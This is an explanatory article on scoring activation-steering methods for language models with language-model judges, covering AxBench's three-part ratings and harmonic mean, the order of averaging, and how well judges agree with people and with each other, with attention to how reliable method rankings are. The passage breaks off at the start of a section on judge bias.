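# Scoring Activation Steering with Language-Model Judges: Run-to-Run Variation and the Reliability of Method Rankings

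## Steering a language model and comparing steering methods

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to each word, while it generates text. Usually, a researcher finds a direction in the activations associated with some content, such as gambling, and adds it as the model writes to shift the text towards gambling. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the technique is appealing because it usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and takes little compute to apply.

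Activation steering came to language models from computer vision. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces it from work on image generators in 2016, through the first learned steering vectors for text in 2022, to the interpretability researchers who took it up for AI safety from late 2023. By then there were many ways to find a steering direction but no common test of them. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford, provided one. Its protocol, which later work has widely copied, is to steer a model towards hundreds of concepts and have a second language model, the judge, grade the results. Training, generation and grading all involve chance, so repeating the procedure may produce a different ranking of methods.

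### The edit and its strength

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At any given layer each token has a vector h, typically a few thousand numbers long. Steering replaces it with

h ← h + αw

where w is the steering vector and α sets how far to push.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three concepts for tuning, one of which was "terms related to online gambling and casinos". The simplest way to get w for this concept is to run the model on texts that mention betting and roulette and on texts that do not, average h within each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If a user then asks how to repot a houseplant and the steering works, the answer still explains repotting but also refers to gambling or casinos.

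In AxBench, w nearly always has length one, and α is the steering factor, which the experimenter varies, multiplied by the concept's largest activation in a reference dataset. A factor of 1.0 therefore adds the concept at about the highest strength it reaches naturally in that dataset.

A larger factor usually makes the output express more of the concept and follow the instruction less closely. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. As α grows, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, while the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, its prediction loss rises as ½Vα², where V measures how unevenly the steering vector affects the possible next tokens. Because there is no linear term, a small α raises the loss very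 little, but the loss rises faster as α grows.

For real transformers they prove what happens at the far end. The model's final scores for the next token have the form

LN(h + αw + R(α)) · U

Here LN is a normalisation step that rescales a vector to a standard size, R(α) is the later layers' combined response to the edit, and U converts the result into one score per token. R(α) stays bounded as α grows, so αw eventually becomes much larger than both h and R(α). Normalisation then removes the length of αw, leaving LN(w) · U. The prompt entered the formula through h, which no longer affects the result, so a model steered that hard produces the same distribution over next tokens whatever the user asked.

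Experiments agree that stronger steering makes models follow instructions less well, but its effect on the concept is less regular. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that raising the steering factor lowered the instruction-following rating for every method. The concept rating rose more or less steadily in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. *Steerable by Design* (2026) shows that the trade-off can be abrupt. With a difference-of-means vector on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, doubling the factor from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82, while the combined score for fluency and instruction-following fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a factor of 4, the text was no longer coherent and the combined score was 0.04, yet the concept score was still rising. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026)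 traces part of the damage to repetition within a single output.

Sample outputs in AxBench illustrate the pattern. The instruction asks for an explanation of natural selection, and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". At a factor of 0.2, the model gives an ordinary explanation with a playground analogy, and the judge finds no trace of the concept. At 1.0, it describes a meadow of varied creatures at sunset, which is still recognisably about evolution. At 1.2, it writes about picnics and laughter instead of natural selection.

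Because of this trade-off, a steering method's score depends on the factor used, so a comparison between two methods partly reflects the factor chosen for each.

### The methods in the rankings

Prompting is the simplest alternative to activation steering. In AxBench, a language model writes a prompt with instructions to include the concept, and this prompt goes before the user's instruction in the target model's input.

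Fine-tuning changes the model by further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts all the weights until responses that contain the concept become likely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to the original weights, so it has far fewer parameters to learn. AxBench counts LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) as a fine-tuning baseline, although it does not change the weights. LoReFT learns a small correction to the activations of the prompt's tokens that depends on those activations.

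Difference-in-means (DiffMean) is the averaging method from the gambling example, and it needs no training beyond computing the two averages. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations and can rebuild any one activation from a few of them. A language model then writes a short description of each direction, and the experimenter steers towards a concept by adding the direction whose description matches it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with AxBench, trains a single direction both to detect the concept in text and to produce it when added to the activations.

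RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering) is a training objective that can be used to train a steering vector, a LoRA or a LoReFT, so RePS results in a table need to be labeled with the one that was trained. Each training item pairs a response that contains the concept with one that does not. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second when the steering edit is applied. It also trains the opposite preference, which for a steering vector is done with the concept's direction removed from the activations.

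### How AxBench is built

AxBench steers the instruction-tuned versions of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma-2-9B at layers 20 and 31. Each of these four sites has its own list of 500 concepts. The concepts are descriptions that language models wrote for directions in existing sparse autoencoders, so the lists include items such as "Layout attributes in a UI design context" along with more natural topics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions lean towards particular tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that the concepts do not define behaviours and that the test instructions were not tailored to them.

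Each concept has 144 training examples, half positive and half negative. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses, working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The negatives are unsteered responses from the Gemma model, and the benchmark reuses them across concepts to save money. The training total at each site is 36,216 examples, which is 500 × 72 plus 216, so the shared pool appears to hold only 216 negatives. An oddity in that pool would affect the DiffMean vector of every concept that draws on it, so the 500 results at a site are not fully independent.

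Each supervised method trains a separate intervention for each concept, so its entry in the AxBench table averages the results of hundreds of small training runs, each affected by chance. The exception is SFT, which was run on only the first 20 concepts, and only on the smaller Gemma, because retraining whole models takes so much compute.

The benchmark tests steering methods on Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of everyday instructions. For each concept, it draws ten instructions and generates a reply of up to 128 tokens to each one at each of 14 steering factors. Five of the instructions are used to choose the factor, and the other five are used for the final score. Across all concepts, this produces 70,000 outputs for one steering method at one site.

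A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but steered text, such as houseplant advice that also mentions casinos, has no answer key. Older automatic measures are poor substitutes. Macocco and colleagues point out that perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, can be low for a repeated phrase and high for fluent but elaborate prose. They add that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, does not measure changes in how a model writes. They did find that some easily computed statistics track a judge's ratings well, but they took the judge as the standard. A program can check for a concept only when it amounts to a mechanical rule, such as including a telephone number, and even for those concepts the RePS experiments of Wu and colleagues used a language model to rate fluency and instruction-following. AxBench's judge rates every output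 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the steering score combines the three ratings so that a failure on any one pulls down the overall score.

### What a ranking asserts

Repeating a steering experiment can give different results. Training may start from random values and shuffle its examples, and generation draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices. A replicate run repeats the whole procedure with the same settings and a different seed. The seed normally does not control a judge that runs on another company's servers, so grading can vary even when every earlier step is the same.

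An experimenter uses a development set of concepts or instructions to choose settings such as the steering factor or the learning rate, and keeps a held-out set apart for the final score. Xu and colleagues, for instance, give each concept 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the factor and 30 for the test. The separation matters because when an experimenter tries many settings on a few items, the best score is usually partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new items.

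Xu and colleagues scored steering methods from 0 to 4 on 72 concepts. On Gemma-2-9B, a vector trained with RePS averaged 2.56, compared with 1.98 for DiffMean. Strictly, this result covers only those 72 concepts and their test questions, but most readers will take it to mean that RePS would also do better on other concepts of the same sort. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes these two readings as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. The broader reading has to account for chance in which items were included in the benchmark.

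The ranking of RePS and DiffMean here depends on the mix of concepts. A third of the 72 concepts require an exact surface form, such as the string "(i.e.,". On these, DiffMean scores close to zero in all three of the benchmark's domains, while RePS scores between 1.64 and 2.12. On the other two thirds, the published scores average 2.93 for DiffMean and 2.87 for RePS. RePS therefore leads when a third of the targets are exact strings, but these scores give no reason to prefer it for a set of concepts without such targets.

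Even with the population settled, the measured gap can mislead in two ways. The international vocabulary of metrology, published by the JCGM (the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology), defines random error as the component that "varies in an unpredictable manner" across replicate measurements. Systematic error, in the JCGM definition, is the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Write μ for the score a method deserves, b for its systematic error and e for its random error in one run. The measured gap between methods A and B is then

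(μ_A − μ_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Only the first bracket is the quantity of interest. Averaging over n independent replicate runs divides the typical size of the last bracket by √n, so four runs halve it, but averaging does not change the middle bracket. The middle bracket is zero if the judge's bias is the same for both methods. But if the judge overrates text full of casino words, then in every run it will favour whichever method produces more of that text.

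Which errors count as random depends on what the replicate runs vary. For example, the sampled pool of shared negatives might favor DiffMean by chance, and a fresh pool might favor it less. If every replicate run reuses the same training data, DiffMean has the same advantage each time, so the runs will agree closely but share the same error.

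## How a judge model scores a steered output

AxBench's judge is GPT-4o mini, which also generated the benchmark's positive training examples. It rates concept, instruction and fluency in three separate calls, giving each a subscore of 0, 1 or 2.

### The three judge prompts

Every call begins with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and focus on one quality. Wu and colleagues call the reply a "sentence fragment" in the prompts, which suits outputs that stop at 128 tokens even if the model has not finished.

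| Subscore | What the judge sees | What it must ignore | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept description and the reply | Grammar, logical coherence | Absent | Present, but minimal or awkward | Fully and naturally worked in |
| Instruct | The instruction and the reply | Grammar, coherence, informativeness | Unrelated | Related only slightly or indirectly | Clearly and directly related |
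| Fluency | The reply alone | Completeness, relevance, wider coherence, informativeness | Incomprehensible, repetitive or otherwise very unnatural | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Fluent and almost perfect |

The instruct subscore measures only whether the reply is on the instruction's topic, so a confident but wrong account of how to repot a houseplant could still get a 2. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which tested SAE directions with a new labelling method on AxBench's protocol, reports an extreme case. When asked to draw a house in text characters, the steered model produced rows of the word "hypertrophy", and the judge gave the reply 2 for the instruction and 0 for fluency.

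No call checks whether the concept is relevant to the answer. In another of their examples, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translates "good evening" into French and then adds a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this output 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, although the warning has nothing to do with the question.

The instructions in the concept prompt also conflict. The judge must disregard grammar and coherence, but give an awkward mention of the concept a 1 and a natural mention a 2. Clumsy wording can therefore lower a reply's scores for both concept and fluency.

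AxBench's prompts describe each level in a phrase and include no rated examples, so the judge has to decide what separates a 0 from a 1. The "hypertrophy" house got 0 for the concept "training", even though hypertrophy is the muscle growth that weight training produces. The judge also gave 0 for the concept "ornithology" to a biography in which Walt Disney starts life as a bird among finches and sparrows. A strict reader could defend that rating, since ornithology is the study of birds, but the prompt does not specify how strict to be. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that adding a few worked examples to the prompt might help.

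The concept rating does better on clearer texts. Wu and colleagues also used it to detect concepts in texts already labelled as containing the concept or not. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense, to make the test harder. Averaged over the four sites, a text with the concept scored higher than one without it about 93% of the time, counting ties as half. However, GPT-4o mini itself wrote the texts with the concept, and steered text is often much less clear-cut.

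In all three calls, the judge must write a short explanation before it gives the score. A language model writes its output in order, so the score can draw on the evidence in the explanation. Wu and colleagues report that explaining first significantly outperformed asking for the score directly, but they give no figures.

### Why the ratings are separate

Wu and colleagues also tried a single prompt that contained both the instruction and the concept. It worked poorly because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. This would also have biased the choice of steering factor towards zero, because an unsteered model follows instructions best.

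The fluency rating prevents a model from scoring well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the instruction. One of AxBench's sample outputs, for the concept of positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, comes close to this. A vector trained to make the concept's example responses more likely produced a jumble that included "a good time will be people!" and a mention of happy friends. The judge, which was told to ignore grammar when rating the concept, correctly gave the jumble 1 for concept and 0 for fluency. The instruct rating was also 0, so the reply would have failed even without the fluency check.

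These reasons support having separate ratings. They do not explain why each rating has three levels rather than, say, five or ten.

### From three subscores to one score

AxBench combines the subscores of an output with the harmonic mean. If c, i and f are the concept, instruct and fluency subscores, the score is

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and S = 0 if any subscore is 0. There are 27 possible sets of ratings but only five possible scores:

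- Any set with a zero gives 0. This covers 19 of the 27 sets.
- Three 1s give 1.
- Two 1s and a 2 give 3/(1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2.
- One 1 and two 2s give 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.
- Three 2s give 2.

AxBench's sample outputs for the natural selection instruction show most of these values. The prompted model compared evolution to a sculptor at work and then explained it through birds' beaks. The judge rated this reply 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. It gave ReFT-r1's sunset meadow reply, at a steering factor of 1.0, ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. An SAE direction at a factor of 4.0 produced a reply that described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants, and the judge gave it the same ratings. The playground analogy, at a factor of 0.2, was on topic and got 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, but its score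 is 0 because the judge rated it 0 for the concept.

The ratings printed for the picnic passage, at a factor of 1.2, are probably a copying error. They are 0, 2 and 1, the same as those for the playground analogy just before it, and they do not fit the passage, which is described in its heading as fluent but irrelevant. The score would be 0 either way, because ratings that fitted the passage would include a 0 for the instruction.

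With an ordinary average, a perfectly fluent, on-topic reply with no trace of the concept would score (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33, more than a reply rated 1 on everything. Under the harmonic mean, the first reply scores 0 and the second scores 1. The harmonic mean suits the benchmark's purpose because a reply that doesn't reflect the steering should not earn credit for being a good answer.

The harmonic mean also makes a subscore's change from 0 to 1 matter much more than a change from 1 to 2. If the other two subscores are 2, the first change raises the steering score from 0 to 1.5, while the second adds only 0.5. If the other two are 1, the gains are 1 and 0.2. A judge that wavers between 0 and 1 on borderline outputs therefore moves the steering score three to five times as much as one that wavers between 1 and 2.

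Every non-zero score lies between 1 and 2, so a method's average limits the share of its outputs that can have scored above zero. DiffMean averaged 0.239 over AxBench's four sites, so between 12% and 24% of its held-out outputs must have scored above zero. For a weak method, the steering score mostly reflects how often outputs score above zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, which puts its share between 45% and 89%.

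The score for a single concept is even coarser, because it averages only five held-out outputs. If the score of one output rises from 0 to 1.5, the concept's score rises by 0.3, which is more than DiffMean's average score over the whole benchmark.

### The order of averaging

To turn many rated outputs into one number, an experimenter can either compute the harmonic mean of the three subscores for each output and average the results, or average each subscore over all outputs and take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Wu and colleagues define the harmonic mean for a single generation and report the "mean overall score" for each method, which is the first approach. Jørgensen and Hansen explicitly describe the same approach in their description of the AxBench procedure.

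A method's score can depend heavily on whether the harmonic mean is taken for each reply or over the averaged subscores. Suppose method A, steering towards gambling, writes two replies to the houseplant question. One is entirely about casinos and is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The other explains repotting without mentioning gambling and is rated 0, 2 and 2. Each reply has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average over the replies is 0. The averaged subscores are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2.

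Method B produces two replies that each get subscores of 1, 1 and 2, because both mention repotting and casinos a little. Its score is 1.2 whether we average the subscores first or score each reply first. Averaging the subscores first makes the two methods look equal, although none of method A's replies combined the concept with an answer. Because the harmonic mean is concave, averaging the subscores first never gives a lower result than averaging the per-output scores, and it usually gives a higher one.

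*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures to show the size of the gap on real data. Its benchmark, MAxBench, tests steering towards broad categories such as animals, countries or days of the week. It keeps AxBench's three ratings but uses Qwen-3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, as the judge. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, the best steering method averaged 1.64 for the concept, 1.43 for the instruction and 1.87 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is 1.63, but the AxBench score in the same table is 1.22. The score is lower because outputs rated highly on one quality were often rated poorly on another.

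Across all outputs in MAxBench, concept and instruct ratings were negatively correlated, and fluency was only weakly related to the other measures. The three subscores therefore carry different information, so it matters whether a single output scores well on all three.

MAxBench adds a fourth measure, diversity, because a vector for "animals" that always produces cats could get the top concept score. A language model lists the animals mentioned across a method's outputs and sorts them into groups such as mammals and birds. The benchmark then computes the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, once for the animals and once for the groups, where p is the share of mentions that go to one animal or group. Entropy is zero if every mention is of the same animal and highest if the mentions are spread evenly. The benchmark scales each entropy to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two to get a diversity score from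 0 to 2.

The overall MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of concept, instruct, fluency and diversity. Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, so this score cannot be computed for each output and then averaged, as the AxBench score is. The published figures are consistent with averaging each component first and then taking the harmonic mean. For the best method, which has a diversity of 1.53, the harmonic mean of the four averages is 1.60, and the table gives 1.59. The method appears to score higher on MAxBench than on AxBench, 1.59 against 1.22, even though MAxBench adds a diversity requirement. The rise comes from the order of averaging, so the two columns should not be compared.

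Adding diversity to the score can also change which method ranks higher. On Gemma-3-1B, prompting beats a single DiffMean vector on the AxBench score, 0.61 to 0.41, but trails it on the MAxBench score, 0.98 to 1.04, because its outputs were less diverse (0.90 against 1.42). The MAxBench gap of 0.06 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.16 that Appapogu and colleagues report for the two scores.

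### The number of judge calls

Rating every output of one steering method at one site takes

500 concepts × 10 instructions × 14 factors × 3 ratings = 210,000 judge calls.

Eight of the methods in AxBench's table have a steering factor, so grading every output they produced at all four sites would take about 6.7 million calls.

Most of these calls are used to choose the factor. The final score uses only the five held-out instructions at the chosen factor, or 500 × 5 × 3 = 7,500 ratings. Wu and colleagues' public code has separate commands for evaluating the instructions used to choose the factor and those used in the final test. An experimenter who graded the held-out outputs only at the chosen factor would need 105,000 calls to choose the factor and 7,500 for the test, or 112,500 in all. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor to choose, so each would need only 7,500 calls.

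The number of calls helps explain the choice of a small judge. Wu and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If a call uses about 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, 210,000 calls cost roughly $25. A judge at 20 times the price would cost about $500 for each method and site, and replicate runs would multiply that cost.

### Other judges and other scales

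Later studies often keep AxBench's three ratings but change the model that gives them. It is not always clear which model was the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen name GPT-4o when they describe the benchmark and GPT-4o-mini when they discuss whether the judge might be biased. Wu and colleagues identify their judge as the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, but they accessed it through the general name "gpt-4o-mini", which a provider can later redirect to a newer version. Open models avoid this problem because other researchers can download the same judge and run it again. MAxBench uses an open judge, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses another open model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

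*Steerable by Design* keeps the three ratings but, instead of merging them into one score, plots the concept rating against the harmonic mean of the instruct and fluency ratings. The plot shows how much quality a method loses as the concept gets stronger. In one experiment, the researchers trained an attacker to undo the steering. Every step needed a new rating, so they fine-tuned a local judge for this experiment. Separately, they used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to pick out good-quality SAE directions for training their own model.

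Xenos and colleagues use two scales. For AxBench's concepts, they keep the 0-to-2 ratings and the harmonic mean. For emotions and personality traits, the judge rates the same three qualities from 0 to 100, and the published score is the highest trait rating a method reaches while fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%. Raising fluency from 86 to 100 therefore doesn't improve the score, but a fluency of 84 excludes a setting however strongly it expresses the trait. Under a harmonic mean, a small loss of fluency would lower the score slightly, and a stronger trait could make up for it.

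A score on any of these scales is hard to interpret without the unsteered model's score. On Gemma-2-9B, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose scored 82.4 for personality and 89.4 for emotion. The unsteered model scored 60.7 and 23.2, so steering added about 22 points for personality and 66 for emotion. On the AxBench concepts, the unsteered models that Xenos and colleagues tested scored between 0.15 and 0.17. AxBench's own table has no unsteered row, so it is unclear how much of SAE steering's 0.165 average an unsteered Gemma would also have scored.

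Scores with the same name may use different formulas or test items. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, use a judge that rates only coherence, from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (excellent), and rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. They also report a "steering score", which they attribute to AxBench but describe as a geometric mean, the cube root of c × i × f. The result differs little from the harmonic mean. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.59 instead of 1.5, ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give 1.26 instead of 1.2, and any zero rating still gives a score of 0.

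The choice of test items makes a much larger difference. Becker and colleagues list their method at 1.151 on the larger Gemma model, beside 0.624 for RePS. The RePS score matches the one for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B on Wu and colleagues' leaderboard, which uses AxBench's concepts as targets. The score of 1.151 equals the average of Becker and colleagues' scores on fifteen other datasets, which cover behaviours such as seeking wealth or coordinating with other AI systems. The two scores come from different targets, so the gap between them does not show which method steers better.

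## Checking the judge against people and other judges

The usual way to check a judge is to have people rate some of the same outputs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small check of this kind on AxBench's judge, in which five people each rated 30 steered outputs from six methods on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The Pearson correlation was 0.57 among the people's ratings and 0.58 between the judge's ratings and theirs. The paper uses the same judge and the same three prompts in its own benchmark, SteerScope, and cites the similarity of the two correlations as support for the judge's ratings.

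### Single outputs and averages

A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring 0.58 gives 0.34, so one person's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in the judge's. The judge is therefore a weak guide to how a particular person would rate a particular output.

Two people's ratings correlated at 0.57, no better than the 0.58 between AxBench's judge and a person. Suppose each person's rating is a shared opinion of the output plus an independent error. The shared opinion then accounts for 57% of the variation in one person's ratings, and those ratings correlate √0.57 ≈ 0.755 with it. A judge that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly would also correlate 0.755 with each person. The 0.58 for AxBench's judge therefore implies a correlation of 0.58/0.755 ≈ 0.77 with the shared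 opinion, so on these figures the judge is about as good as one more person. The average of five people's ratings would be better, with a correlation of about 0.93 with the shared opinion.

Averaging over outputs also reduces the judge's error. Suppose its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the 0-to-2 scale. About 41% of their variance is then error, so the typical error on one output is 0.5 points. The error falls to about 0.23 points when averaged over the five held-out outputs for one concept, and to about 0.01 over the 2,500 held-out outputs for one method at one site. The judge may therefore rank methods reliably even if it cannot do so for individual outputs, provided its errors are independent from one output to the next.

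The correlation does not test that condition, and it does not show whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. A judge that rated every output half a point too high could still correlate perfectly with people. The correlation also depends on the mix of methods. Some steering methods often produce broken text and others rarely do, so much of the 0.58 could come from the judge telling broken outputs from fluent ones. The judge's correlation with people might be lower within a single method.

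Thirty outputs are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.28 to 0.78, and having more people rate the same outputs narrows it only a little. The similarity between 0.57 and 0.58 is therefore weak evidence that the judge and a person are equally good.

The check is even less able to detect bias that affects one method more than another. If the outputs were split equally among the six methods, each contributed five. Even if all five people's ratings were averaged, the judge's average error on one method would be uncertain by about half a point either way. The check also covered only one model and layer, while SteerScope applies the judge to 23 methods on two models. Several of those methods, such as the flow-based FLAS, date from 2026 and cannot have been among AxBench's six.

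The judge's quality may vary by subscore. Bavaresco (2025) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, which has more than 70,000 items with human judgments, and found that language models agreed well with people on some tasks, such as instruction following, but that agreement varied across tasks and even within them. Asking the model to reason before answering, much as AxBench's judge explains itself before rating, did not reliably improve agreement. A single correlation does not show whether the AxBench judge's concept ratings are as good as its instruct ratings.

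### Three judges on the same outputs

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) proposes a steering method that adjusts a model's attention layers. It checks its judge in two ways, one of which is a comparison with a human rater. GPT-4o mini and one postgraduate student rated 50 outputs under the same prompt, half from AxBench's task and half from an open-ended writing task. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was about 0.70. The version used isn't affected if one rater is consistently more lenient by the same amount. With only one human rater, the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement was due to the judge.

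One of their examples shows how much small disagreements can matter. The instruction asks what drawers to have for clothes, and the concept is scientific terms related to research findings. The judge rated the prompted model's reply 1 on all three subscores, while the student differed only in giving it 2 for fluency. The other reply came from a model trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), the objective MetaSteer uses. The judge rated it 2 on all three, while the student differed only in giving it 1 for the instruction. Under AxBench's harmonic mean, the two replies score 1 and 2 with the judge's ratings but 1.2 and 1.5 with the student's, so the DPO model's lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3.

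For the second check, Jafari and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the same outputs, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled across outputs. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With all the outputs pooled, it was 0.81. Broken down by method on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, it varied widely:

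| Method | Krippendorff's α | Intraclass correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| LoReFT | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LAT | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| DiffMean | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

(LAT and PCA both take the steering vector from the main direction of variation in the activations, or in differences between them.)

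The pooled figure is higher than all but one of the figures for single methods. Pooling mixes good outputs with bad ones, which raises D_e, and judges easily agree that a fluent reply is better than a garbled one. The spread of ratings can change alpha a lot even when the judges disagree equally often. Suppose two judges differ by one point on 20 of 100 outputs, so that D_o, measured in squared points, is 0.2. If the ratings are spread evenly over 0, 1 and 2, D_e is 1.33 and alpha is 0.85. If the 20 disputed outputs each get a 1 and a 2, and all other ratings are 2, D_e is only 0.18 and alpha is about −0.1.

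DPO's 0.33 could therefore mean that its outputs were all of similar quality, that they were hard to judge, or both. Jafari and colleagues suggest that DPO may express concepts more subtly. The judges agreed least on the outputs of DPO, which is the training objective behind the paper's proposed method.

A difference in leniency lowers alpha but not the intraclass correlation, so a large gap between the two suggests that the judges ordered the outputs similarly but used different parts of the scale. The gap is largest for DPO and prompting. Jafari and colleagues report that one judge was consistently more lenient and name these two methods as examples.

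A judge that is more lenient towards DPO and prompting raises their scores relative to DiffMean or LoRA. The order of the methods was still stable across the three judges in this study, which suggests that the differences in leniency were small compared with the gaps between methods.

### Different judges and different wordings

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steer answers to climate questions towards one of four values, such as social justice or scientific accuracy. The judge, DeepSeek-Chat, compares a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and picks the one that puts more emphasis on a named value, or calls a tie. Pan and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because ratings from 0 to 10 barely tracked the steering strength (R² below 0.03).

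Their measure, the net steering effect, is how often the steered answer wins on the target value minus how often it wins, on average, on the other three, with ties counting as half a win. Their main claim is that a correction for the overlap between the four steering vectors raises this effect. To check that the claim did not depend on the judge, they had GPT-4o judge nine methods again on the same 50 questions. Eight of the methods form pairs, with and without the correction, for four ways of finding the vectors:

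| How the vectors were found | Gain from the correction, DeepSeek | Gain from the correction, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference over many prompts (contrast) | +11.3 points | +11.7 points |
| Difference from one pair of prompts (ActAdd) | +5.7 | +2.2 |
| Main direction of variation (RepE) | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Classifier weights (probe) | +2.3 | −2.5 |

The judges agree that the correction helps contrast vectors most, and they nearly agree on how much. They also agree on whether it raises or lowers scores for ActAdd and RepE, but not for probes. The scores of individual methods varied more between judges. Uncorrected probe steering went from 1.5% and eighth place under DeepSeek to 8.1% and second place under GPT-4o.

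Scores from two other judges supported the main result. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the correction's gain for contrast vectors was 7.4 points on 100 questions. The other judge was a local copy of Llama-3.1-8B, with its most probable answer taken as its judgment. On 200 questions, the gain was 9.5 points with Llama and 8.1 with DeepSeek.

The judges agreed much less on individual comparisons. DeepSeek and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement by chance, which was about 33% here:

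κ = (0.592 − 0.328)/(1 − 0.328) ≈ 0.39

Ties do not explain all of the disagreement. When both judges picked a winner, they picked different ones 27% of the time.

The wording of the question also changed the verdicts. Pan and colleagues asked DeepSeek to compare the corrected and uncorrected answers directly on 50 items. The corrected answer won 40% of the time when DeepSeek was asked which answer placed more emphasis on the value, 48% when asked which expressed it more strongly, and 66% when asked which prioritized it more. Any two wordings gave the same verdict on only 46% to 60% of items, although some of this disagreement would appear even if the judge answered the same question twice. Pan and colleagues had balanced the items so that 20 were likely to favour each side, so the win rates don't estimate which method is better. But they show that a plausible change in the prompt can reverse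 the winner in a sample of this size.

Pan and colleagues also ran a larger human check than AxBench's. Annotators compared 240 pairs of answers without knowing which was steered. Their majority verdict agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.41 among the three annotators who finished the whole set. This comparison favors the judge because taking a majority removes some individual error. The majority's agreement with the judge would therefore tend to be higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, even if the judge were no better than a single annotator. Pan and colleagues dropped a fifth annotator, whose labels barely correlated with the other annotators' or with the judge's. Excluding someone partly for disagreeing with the judge raises the measured agreement with the judge.

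The annotators' choices support the claim that the correction helps, though the samples are small. On the target value, they preferred the steered answer in 33% of pairs with the correction (16 of 49) and 15% without it (7 of 47). The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 34 percentage points.

In the judge's verdicts, most of the gain from the correction came from the other three values, where the steered answer's win rate fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. The human annotators' choices do not clearly show the same drop. They picked the steered answer on those values about equally often with the correction (14%) and without it (12%). The two results may be compatible, because the human figures count a tie as a loss.

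### Why bias does not average out

Pan and colleagues rely on averages to smooth out disputed verdicts. This reduces random error but not a bias that differs between methods.

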